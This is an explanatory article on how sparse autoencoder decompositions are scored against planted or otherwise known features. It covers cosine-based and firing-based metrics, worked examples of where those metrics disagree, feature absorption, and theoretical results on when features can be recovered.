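# Grading unsupervised decompositions of neural networks against known ground-truth features

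## Why unsupervised decompositions need an answer key

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it begins by splitting the network's internal activity into parts that a person can study one at a time. The most widely used tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, is unsupervised, meaning it learns from examples of the activity alone, with no description of what the parts should be. This is useful because nobody has a list of the parts of a language model, but without such a list there is nothing to check the output against. Some researchers therefore run the same methods in settings where they know the right parts, keep that knowledge out of the training, and use it afterwards to grade the result.

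### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes an input in layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one place for one input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) decomposes Pythia-70M, a small language model in which the activations that pass from layer to layer have 512 numbers each. One can picture such an activation as an arrow from the origin in a 512-dimensional space.

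Dividing an activation into its individual numbers, or neurons, often fails because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". They usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. If the features have values f₁, f₂, f₃, … and directions w₁, w₂, w₃, …, the activation is the sum f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …. This sum is linear in the feature values, but the feature values can be complicated functions of the input.

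Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and committed to none. They found "any function of the input" too loose, since "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. They thought "any property that people understand" was too narrow, because a network might rely on something that people do not understand yet. They leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", but conceded that this is slightly circular. Without an agreed definition, nobody can simply list a language model's features and grade a decomposition against them.

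A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Networks can therefore represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

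*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with three features in two dimensions. The features are arrows of length one, pointing at 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face. A feature's reading is how far the activation extends along its arrow. If only the 12 o'clock feature is active, with value 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −½. These two false readings are interference. The network can remove them with a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, and recovery is then exact.

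If the features at 12 and 4 are both active with value 1, their arrows add up to an arrow of length one pointing at 2 o'clock, and each feature's reading is ½ instead of 1. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are active, so no method can tell those two cases apart. Superposition causes little error only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

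### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train in the hope of undoing superposition. Its input is an activation x of the network under study, and its output is a reconstruction x̂ of the same activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder, which uses the matrix E and the offset c to turn the activation into a longer list z, whose entries are the latents. The ReLU makes each latent either zero (off) or positive (on). The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space, and each latent that is on adds its own column, scaled by its value, to the reconstruction. Together, the columns form the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

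Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the latent values, and the experimenter sets its weight λ. Without the sparsity term, the SAE could copy every activation perfectly by using two latents per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative, which would explain nothing. The sparsity term forces the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few directions. Researchers usually report L0, the average number of latents that are on, and explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

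Later designs mostly change how the few active latents are chosen. Six of them recur in the experiments on known features, and the descriptions here follow Shi and colleagues and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*:

- L1: the design above, whose penalty has the side effect of shrinking the values of active latents.
- TopK: no penalty; the SAE keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.
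- BatchTopK: the same selection over a whole batch of inputs, so that k is an average and some inputs use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU: each latent has its own learned threshold and is off below it, with a penalty on the number of latents that are on.
- Matryoshka: the first stretch of the dictionary must reconstruct the activation alone, then a longer stretch, and so on, which pushes common, general features to the front.
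- Matching Pursuit: no separate encoder; the SAE picks the decoder direction that fits the activation best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder k times.

### What a low loss leaves open

Cunningham and colleagues stated that the aim is for every true feature of the network to approximately match some direction in the dictionary. The loss cannot include a term for this because the true directions are unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovery of the true structure as a separate endpoint from reconstruction and sparsity.

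An SAE can lower its loss by learning a worse dictionary. Suppose a network has "dog" and "golden retriever" features with perpendicular directions. Each has value 1 when active, and the second is active only when the first is. An SAE with one latent matching each feature reconstructs everything perfectly, and its sparsity term on a golden retriever is 2. Now suppose a second SAE replaces the golden retriever latent with one that points halfway between the two directions, and its dog latent fires only for other breeds. Reconstruction is still perfect, but a golden retriever now activates only one latent, with value √2, so the sparsity term falls to about 1.41. This dictionary is worse because its "dog" latent is off for golden retrievers. Interpretability researchers call this absorption and have found it in language models.

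In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with some features far more frequent than others. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions. Because 71% leaves room for a better fit, this experiment alone does not rule out that a near-perfect reconstruction would find the features, but the dog example shows that this is not true in general.

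Bricken and colleagues also worried that, because an SAE trains only on activations, its latents could reflect patterns in the data that the network never uses. They addressed this for particular latents by intervening on them. For instance, when they switched off a latent that fired on Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. For the dictionary as a whole, they looked for an equivalent of the test loss that guides most machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on a mixture of signals, including reading examples by eye and measuring reconstruction error. Another was performance on toy models with a known ground truth, which they described as "crucial to our early progress".

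### Labels for training and labels for marking

Researchers usually use labels when a method might be learning the wrong thing. In interpretability, a standard tool for this is the linear probe, a linear classifier that learns to predict labels such as "French" and "not French" from activations. Training picks the direction that best predicts the labels, so a probe can't discover a property that nobody thought to label.

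Shi and colleagues point out that networks with random, untrained weights already make many properties of the input linearly readable, so a successful probe does not show that a trained network uses the property. A poor probe result also does not show that the property is absent. In their example, a network stores two independent on-off features as opposite directions in a single dimension. No linear readout can explain more than half the variance of either feature, but a readout with a ReLU approaches perfection as the features become rarer.

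An answer key consists of the same sort of labels, but researchers use them only after training the SAE on activations alone. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* with a model that predicts chess moves. They trained SAEs on the model's activations, with no other information about the board, and then checked whether some latent was on when, say, a knight stood on f3.

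The line between training and grading is slightly blurred. For one of their scores, Karvonen and colleagues used labels from 1,000 games to select latents that reliably indicate a given piece on a given square, then graded those latents on another 1,000 games. The SAE was already trained by then, so the labels did not affect its decoder directions. Probes trained on the same activations estimate how much there was for the SAE to find.

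### Four ways to know the truth

The most direct way to get an answer key is to plant the features. The experimenter draws a set of directions at random, decides for each sample which features are active and how strongly, and adds up the scaled directions. The sum is used as the "activation", without running a neural network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and record every direction and every firing. The list of true features is complete, so a latent that matches none of them is wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same planted features to check the scores that researchers apply to language models, on the grounds that an SAE's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models.

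The drawback is that the linear representation hypothesis holds because the experimenter made it hold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard their test as a lower bound. An SAE that fails when its own assumptions are true is unlikely to work on a real language model, but passing the test does not show that an SAE will work on one.

Ground truth can also be the mechanism of a small network that the experimenter has written by hand or trained on a very simple task. Such networks suit methods that decompose weights instead of activations. For example, attribution-based parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Shi and colleagues report that it recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some with features in superposition.

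Hand-written weights give an answer key as complete as a planted one. With trained weights, the experimenter knows the task but has to infer the mechanism. Shi and colleagues describe a case where that inference was wrong. A network with 50 hidden neurons, trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, did better than it could have by computing the ReLU perfectly for 50 inputs and ignoring the rest. The researchers who trained it concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Later work found that the target included an unintended linear term, and that the advantage disappeared when this term was removed.

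Board games provide exact labels for a network that was trained rather than designed by hand. Karvonen and colleagues used language models trained on written lists of moves in chess and Othello. The lists don't show the board, but a program can apply the rules to work out, for example, whether a white knight is on f3 after any given move. For chess, this gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 properties, one for each combination of square and type of piece. The researchers also used their knowledge of the game to add some strategic properties, such as the presence of a pinned piece.

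These labels are certain as statements about the game, but the network may not represent them all. Linear probes help show whether it does. They read the chess board from the activations almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 out of 1, but Shi and colleagues note that they scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts. An SAE's weak result on those concepts may therefore partly reflect how the network represents them. The labels can also divide the board differently from the network. Karvonen and colleagues found that latents tend to track "my king" rather than "the white king", and avoided this problem by taking activations only from the point just before White moves.

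In ordinary language models, the nearest equivalent is a narrow task with prompts built from a template. The best-studied one is indirect object identification, in which a prompt mentions Alice and Bob, describes Alice giving someone a snack, and ends just before the recipient's name. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, can fill in "Bob", and earlier research had traced how it does so. Makelov and colleagues took the relevant attributes of the prompt from that research. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per value.

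They then checked these directions against the model with three tests, which Shi and colleagues summarise. Activations rebuilt from the directions had to preserve the model's behaviour on the task, removing the rebuilt part had to destroy that behaviour, and editing two of the components had to change the answer as an activation from a different prompt would. These tests give evidence about what the network uses, which the rules of chess cannot provide. But the directions cover only the attributes that somebody listed, and a difference of averages misses any property that changes the spread of the activations without changing their mean.

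With a chess board or a set of prompts, the researcher chooses the list of features, so a mismatch is ambiguous. A latent that matches nothing on the list may be an error of the SAE or a real feature that the researcher left off, and there is no way to tell which from the labels. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their chess and Othello scores, which they call "sensitive to researcher preconceptions".

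## How a decomposition is scored against known features

Researchers can grade a sparse autoencoder against a complete list of true features in at least two ways. They can compare each latent's decoder direction with the direction of a true feature, or compare the inputs on which the latent fires with the inputs on which the feature is present. Planted features allow both comparisons, because researchers know their directions and the inputs on which they are present. Chess features allow only the second, because the rules of chess determine whether a knight stands on f3 but not which direction in a network's activation space represents that fact.

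### Comparing directions

Let d₁, …, d_N be the true directions and w₁, …, w_L the decoder directions of the latents, all scaled to length one. The cosine similarity of feature i and latent j is the dot product dᵢ·wⱼ. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The scores below use its absolute value, so a latent that points exactly opposite to a feature counts as a perfect match.

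The latents of an SAE come in no particular order, so the grader first has to decide which latent to compare with which feature. The simplest rule is to give every feature its most similar latent. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in an early test on artificial activations and averaged the results, a score they called mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

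MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |dᵢ·wⱼ|

A high MMCS means that most true features have a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. Latents that aren't the closest match for any feature don't affect the score, and the same latent can be the closest match for two features.

The average can also run over the latents, with each latent taking its most similar feature:

MMCS from the latents' side = (1/L) Σⱼ maxᵢ |dᵢ·wⱼ|

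When mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is averaged over latents, it is high if every latent is close to some feature, even if many features have no matching latent. *Group-SAE* (2024), which uses MMCS to compare two SAEs, points out that the result depends on which SAE the maximum is taken over.

An average also hides how the similarities are spread. An MMCS of 0.8 could mean that every feature has a latent at 0.8, or that four fifths of the features have a perfect latent and the rest have nothing close. Many researchers therefore count the features that pass a cut-off τ. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) calls this share the feature recovery rate:

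recovery rate = (number of features with maxⱼ |dᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ τ) / N

The count depends on the cut-off τ. Even a cut-off of 0.9 admits latents up to 26 degrees from the feature's direction, with up to 19% of their squared length perpendicular to it.

To stop one latent from standing in for several features, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which they take from research on separating mixed signals. It allows each latent to match at most one feature:

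MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × max over M of Σ |dᵢ·wⱼ|, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

M is a one-to-one pairing of features with latents, and the maximum is the highest total that any pairing gives. Sixteen features and sixteen latents allow about 21 trillion pairings, but a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) uses an older, greedy alternative, which pairs the feature and latent whose directions are most similar, then repeats with those that remain.

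Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a score for duplication. They find the nearest feature for each latent and count how many different features come up:

uniqueness = (number of features that are nearest to at least one latent) / L

Uniqueness doesn't measure how close each latent is to its nearest feature. In the standard set-up of 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, random latents would score about 0.88, because with so many features, few latents would share the same nearest one.

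### One dictionary, four grades

A small example shows how far these scores can disagree. Suppose three true features lie in a plane at 0, 90 and 45 degrees, and an SAE has learned latents at 0, 0 and 40 degrees. It has found the first feature twice, come within 5 degrees of the third, and missed the second. The absolute cosines are:

| | Latent A (0°) | Latent B (0°) | Latent C (40°) |
|---|---|---|---|
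| Feature at 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.766 |
| Feature at 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.643 |
| Feature at 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.996 |

The latents' best matches are 1, 1 and 0.996, which average 0.999. This is an almost perfect grade for a dictionary that lacks one of the three features. The features' best matches are 1, 0.643 and 0.996, which average 0.880. The missing feature lowers this second average, but the duplicate latent does not lower either average. Uniqueness is 2/3, or 0.667, because latents A and B are both nearest to the feature at 0 degrees.

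MCC is 0.783. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, which pairs A with the feature at 0 degrees, B with the feature at 45 and C with the feature at 90, for 1 + 0.707 + 0.643 = 2.350. The 45-degree feature is therefore matched with B, a duplicate at 0 degrees, although C is only 5 degrees away from it. A person would probably swap B and C, but that pairing totals only 1 + 0 + 0.996 = 1.996, an average of 0.665.

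MCC can therefore be a reasonable grade for the whole dictionary even when its individual pairs are a poor guide to which latent represents which feature. This matters if a researcher later uses the pairs. With a cut-off of 0.9, two of the three features count as recovered when each is matched to its nearest latent, but only one counts under the Hungarian pairing. Greedy pairing gives the pairs a person would choose, but a lower average of 0.665.

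The missed feature still contributes 0.643 to two of these grades because directions in a plane cannot be very far apart. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random latents would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature. The same score can therefore mean very different things in small and large tests. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in eight dimensions and trained SAEs with 16 latents. A TopK SAE reached an MCC of 0.97 and a standard SAE 0.63. By a rough estimate, 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so a score of 0.63 does not mean that the standard SAE recovered nearly two thirds of the features.

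### Dictionaries that are too small or too large

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so an SAE's dictionary will rarely have the right size. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training on their 16,384 features with 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, which here is 4,096, so an SAE could score a perfect 1 even if 12,288 features had no latent.

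The same SAE scores much lower on metrics that average over the true features. If 4,096 features had a perfect latent and the rest had only chance similarities, MMCS from the features' side would be about 0.35 and the recovery rate would be 25%. Both grades are valid, because MCC measures how good the available latents are and MMCS from the features' side measures how much of the network the dictionary covers. MCC matters more for deciding whether to trust a single latent, but a researcher who wants a full inventory of the network needs MMCS from the features' side.

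An SAE with too many latents can still score well. Suppose the SAE in the three-direction example gains a fourth latent at 90 degrees. Every feature now has a good latent of its own, so MMCS from the features' side and MCC both rise to 0.999. The duplicate at 0 degrees is left out of the matching, and a thousand more useless latents could be added without lowering either score. Only uniqueness, at 3/4, reflects the duplicate.

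Sharkey and colleagues found that SAEs recovered the planted features almost completely with dictionaries between one and eight times the true size. They took this as a sign that researchers could simply make the dictionary large enough. Their MMCS averaged each planted feature's similarity to its closest latent, so it ignored surplus latents. The experiment therefore shows that the dictionary contained the true directions, but a user who didn't know the planted features would still have to tell those directions apart from the rest.

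### Comparing firing

To score firing, a researcher treats a latent as a yes-or-no detector of a feature and counts three kinds of input. True positives (TP) are inputs on which the feature is present and the latent fires, false positives (FP) are those on which the latent fires without the feature, and false negatives (FN) are those on which the feature is present and the latent stays off. Then:

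precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is present on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a latent fires on 80 of those and on 120 others. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 score is 0.53. A latent that always fires has perfect recall but a precision of 0.01, so its F1 score is only 0.02. Accuracy is misleading for such a rare feature, because a latent that never fires has an accuracy of 99%.

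As with directions, the average can be taken over latents or over known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the nearest direction, count the latent as firing when its value is above zero, and average the F1 scores over the latents. Features without a latent do not lower this average. Coverage, a score for chess and Othello models, instead averages over properties of the board, using the latent that detects each property best.

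*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) measures precision and recall on each input. Precision is the share of firing latents that correspond to features present in the input, and recall is the share of present features that have a firing latent. Two of the SAE types tested, ReLU and JumpReLU, kept about 90% of their latents on, so they would have looked good on recall alone, but their precision was only about 0.1. Latents firing at random would have the same precision if a tenth of the features were present on each input.

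F1 ignores how strongly a latent fires, so a latent that is barely on counts the same as one that is strongly on. This can make a latent look worse than it is, since a slightly higher threshold might remove most of its false positives. F1 can also be high for a latent whose values are unrelated to how strongly the feature is present. To account for strength, one can correlate each latent's values with each feature's values across many inputs, then apply the Hungarian algorithm to the correlations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call this result MCC too, but below, MCC always refers to the score computed from directions.

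The correlation version of the score depends on both the dictionary and the encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain that a low score could come from good directions with the wrong latents firing, or from bad directions that the encoder partly compensates for. They therefore also report the cosines, precision and recall. The score can also be too high. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested it on artificial representations that mixed the true features, so that no latent tracked a single feature. When the features were strongly correlated, the score still rose to 0.97, because a latent that correlates with one feature also correlates with the others.

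Any score goes up if the researcher uses the labels to choose the best latent or threshold, because with enough candidates some will fit by luck. Joshi and colleagues generated latents at random and found that their correlation score grew roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m latents and n inputs. With 1,000 random latents, the score is about 0.37 on 100 inputs and 0.04 on 10,000. The usual remedy is to choose on one set of inputs and grade on another, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their two sets of 1,000 chess games, so that a latent chosen by luck scores at chance level on the second set. However, if two features always occur together, a held-out set from the same source will not reveal that the latent tracks the wrong one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues pick the best latent on familiar combinations of features and also grade it on combinations missing from the training data, which can expose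 the error. When directions are compared, more inputs do not lower the chance level, because it depends on the number of dimensions and latents.

### A right direction can come with the wrong firing

A claim about a latent's direction is separate from a claim about when it fires, because the decoder sets the direction, while the encoder and the rule that selects the active latents determine when the latent fires. Training pushes these parts to work together only as far as this lowers the loss.

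The worse dictionary in the earlier dog example has both kinds of error. If half of the dogs are golden retrievers, its "dog" latent has a cosine of 1 but a recall of only 0.5, because it doesn't fire on golden retrievers. The other latent points halfway between the two true directions, so it has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. But it fires on every golden retriever and nothing else, so its F1 score for golden retrievers is 1. The first latent would rank higher than the second if the grade used only directions, but lower if it used only firing.

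Barin-Pacela and colleagues observed a similar gap in trained SAEs. With 100 planted features, a TopK SAE learned a fairly good dictionary, whose decoder directions had a cosine of 0.93 with the true ones. But its encoder did poorly, with a precision of only 0.49, so about half of the latents that fired on a typical input corresponded to features that were absent.

There is also a theoretical reason not to infer firing from direction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, any encoder that works can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations equally well but turns on different latents for some inputs. The theorem only shows that such dictionaries exist, and they may be unusual.

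In practice, latents with similar decoder directions often fire on the same data. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares latents from two SAEs trained on GPT-2, one with 768 latents and the other with 1,536. For similar latents, the cosine similarity of their decoder directions correlated highly with a measure of how much they fired on the same data. This justifies using cosine similarity, which takes less compute, to find likely counterparts. But the two SAEs could share the same faults, so the result does not show that latents in either one fire when a true feature is present.

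### Bal's audit of matched latents

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested how often a latent with the right direction fails to fire. A toy network was trained to compress 32 features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature is zero 95% of the time, so on average 1.6 are active at once. The loss weights some features more than others, and the network learned to represent 22 well and drop the other ten.

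Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations and picked two for the audit. The well-trained one kept four latents active per input, and each of the 22 features had a latent whose absolute cosine with it was at least 0.9. The other was deliberately degraded. It kept 13 latents active, and SAEs with that setting recovered 11% of the features on average. For each feature, Bal took the latent with the highest absolute cosine, presented 500 inputs on which only that feature was active, and recorded whether the latent ever fired.

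In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) never fired, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in the well-trained one. The paper's abstract presents both percentages as shares of the features that passed the 0.9 cosine cut-off. This is wrong for the degraded SAE, because the 77% is a share of all 22 matched pairs, and only one of the 17 latents that never fired passed the cut-off, with a cosine of 0.92.

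Chance could account for most of the poor matches. In eight dimensions, 128 random directions would match about 11% of the features at the 0.9 cosine cut-off, the same share that the degraded SAEs recovered. Latents matched this loosely would not be expected to fire for their features, and they did not. The two failures in the well-trained SAE are harder to explain by chance, since both latents had cosines above 0.9999.

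Bal later repeated the training with settings that make the computation exactly reproducible, and the degraded SAE changed a lot. This time 18 of the 22 features passed the cut-off, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had a matched latent that never fired. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 had one, as before. These figures better measure how often a "recovered" feature has a silent latent, but they rest on five cases and one training run per SAE.

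All five cases have the same cause. The toy network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, as the networks of Elhage and colleagues did. Features 1 and 8, for instance, had a cosine of −0.9998. The well-trained SAE learned a latent along their shared line, and because the score ignores sign, this latent counted as an almost perfect match for both. But a latent can only be zero or positive, and this one fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8.

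Keeping the sign of the cosine would remove this problem, because the latent's cosine with feature 8 would then be close to −1. Better training would not help, since a more accurate latent would only bring the absolute cosine closer to 1. A one-to-one matching would also prevent the two features from sharing the latent, but Bal avoided it to keep such collisions visible. The audit tested only the closest latent for each feature, so it does not rule out that one of the other 127 latents fired for feature 8.

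A latent that stays silent when a feature is present can't be used to detect that feature, but its direction can still be useful for changing the network's output. When Bal forced the shared latent to a negative value, which the encoder could never produce, the output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Sparse control tests, which researchers have used on the indirect object identification task, measure how well latents can change the output by editing them and checking the model's answer.

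Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. The true directions of these concepts are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and lowered the cut-off to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the latent matched to one of them never fired.

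## Small synthetic tests and the theory of when recovery is possible

When there are only a handful of planted features, researchers can inspect each SAE latent and see what went wrong. Most small tests use the recipe described earlier, in which researchers add up a few scaled random directions for each sample, train an SAE on the sums alone, and compare its latents with the planted features.

The experimenter can, for instance, make one feature fire only when another does and leave everything else the same. If the SAE recovers the features without this rule but fails with it, the rule caused the failure.

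### The first successes

Sharkey and colleagues used this recipe in 2022 with twice as many features as dimensions. To make the data more like a real network's, they made some features more frequent than others and some more likely to fire together. They had thought an SAE might plausibly reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions, so they were slightly surprised when it recovered the right ones.

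Recovery worked for sparsity penalty weights spanning almost a factor of ten. When the weight was too low, the SAE reconstructed the data well but learned poor directions, so reconstruction error alone was not enough to identify the right weight. Larger dictionaries also needed larger weights.

Sharkey and colleagues also looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the true features. One was agreement between SAEs trained from different starting points, on the reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. This fails if the loss favours the same wrong dictionary every time, and later tests found cases where it does. Their results on a small language model looked quite different from those on planted data, and they planned further tests to find out why.

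### What the theory guarantees

Mathematicians had already studied this problem under the name of dictionary learning. Part of the problem is whether someone who knows all the directions can work out from an activation which features are active. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that can cancel out in a weighted sum. If the spark is greater than 2m, two different combinations of at most m features cannot produce the same activation. If they did, subtracting one from the other would give at most 2m directions that cancel out.

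The three clock-face features have a spark of 3, because all three arrows cancel but no two do. The guarantee therefore covers only one active feature. Two active features can be ambiguous. For example, the features at 12 and 4 with value 1 produce the same activation as the feature at 8 with value −1. Ruling out negative values would remove this ambiguity. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 101, so the guarantee covers up to 50 active features.

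Even when the answer is unique, it can be very hard to compute. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the usual SAE encoder, which is nearly linear, is not expressive enough to find the solutions the theory covers.

Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, studied when the directions can also be recovered from the data. Each planted feature was active at random, independently of the others, with a normally distributed value. They sought the dictionary that reproduces every sample exactly with the smallest sum of absolute feature values. They proved that if the directions are not too similar, the true dictionary is very probably a local minimum of this sum once the number of samples reaches a constant times K log K, where K is the number of features. Earlier guarantees seemed to need a number of samples exponential in K.

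If the true dictionary is a local minimum, no small change to it improves the total. Training that starts nearby will find it, but training that starts elsewhere could settle on another dictionary. The result for random data also covers only dictionaries with as many features as dimensions, which leaves out superposition. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the result to larger dictionaries.

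*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that SAEs generally fail to recover the features fully unless the features are extremely sparse. It analyses a simplified SAE in which the encoder and decoder share a single matrix, there are no offsets, and the loss has no sparsity term. The planted features fire independently, and no two of their directions have a positive cosine, as with opposite pairs or the clock-face arrows.

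For such arrangements, Cui and colleagues derive that the true directions minimise the loss, but the latents can have the wrong values. If the clock-face features have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents come out as 0.3, 0 and 0. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and recovery is exact. Cui and colleagues use "extremely sparse" to mean that almost every sample with any active feature has only one.

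The decomposition in this example gets the firing wrong, even though its directions are exactly right and its MCC would be 1. Part of this error is unavoidable because the three arrows cancel. The values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce the same activation as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so a better encoder could find 0.4 and 0.2, but no method could recover the original values.

The missing sparsity term limits how far the result applies to ordinary SAEs. Without it, an SAE with two latents per dimension can reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the true directions can at best tie for the lowest loss in a dictionary that large. The clock-face directions do not even tie, because an SAE with those directions reconstructs only half of the activation when two of the features have value 1. The claim that the true directions are optimal therefore cannot hold for every dictionary size.

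To check their theory, Cui and colleagues trained SAEs with 200 latents on 20-dimensional activations from a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues. As the planted features became sparser, fewer of them activated each latent on average. This result fits the theory, but the experiment did not measure whether any latent matched a true direction.

Other proofs are more positive. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, for example, proves that SAEs can recover features under its own statistical model of the data. These results need not conflict, because they rest on different assumptions about the features and the training.

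In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives properties that any dictionary must have if it minimises the L1 loss and has an ideal encoder, without assuming where the data came from. One such property is that no latent turns on only when another is on. Independent features can meet this condition, and so can many correlated ones. A "golden retriever" latent that fires only alongside a "dog" latent violates this condition, so the correct dictionary for those two features is not even a local minimum of the loss.

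### Feature absorption

When one feature fires only if another does, researchers call the first the child and the second the parent. Suppose a parent and child have perpendicular directions of length one, and each has value 1 when active. The parent is active alone on 30% of inputs, both are active on 10%, and neither is active on the remaining 60%. The table compares the true dictionary with a merged one that has the same form as the worse dictionary in the dog example.

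| | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average sparsity term | 0.5 | 0.441 |
| Precision of the parent latent | 1 | 1 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 1 | 0.75 |
| F1 of the parent latent | 1 | 0.857 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.854 |

The true dictionary uses one latent on 30% of inputs and two on 10%, for an average of 0.5 per input. The merged dictionary uses one latent on 40% of inputs, for an average of 0.4. Its parent latent fires only on inputs where the parent feature is active, but it misses a quarter of them.

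Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that training produces this result. They planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features fire only when the frequent one did, keeping its frequency at 5%. The rarer feature's latent now pointed along the sum of the two directions, and the frequent feature's latent stopped firing when the rarer feature was active. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

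Chanin and colleagues also proved that the loss falls steadily on the way from the true dictionary to the merged one. They subtract δ times the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder, and add δ times the parent's direction to the child latent's decoder. Reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. If p is the share of inputs with both features and q the share with the parent alone, then:

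average sparsity term = q + p(2 − δ)

In the example above, the sparsity term falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Part of this drop occurs because the proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer than one. With the length fixed at one, the term is q + p(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which still falls steadily, but only to 0.441.

Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's value vary a little, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs where both features had value 1, and it didn't fire at all when the parent's value was 0.75. The merged latent adds parent and child in a fixed ratio, so the parent's latent only supplies whatever part of the parent's value is left over. F1 doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires, so it would miss much of this problem.

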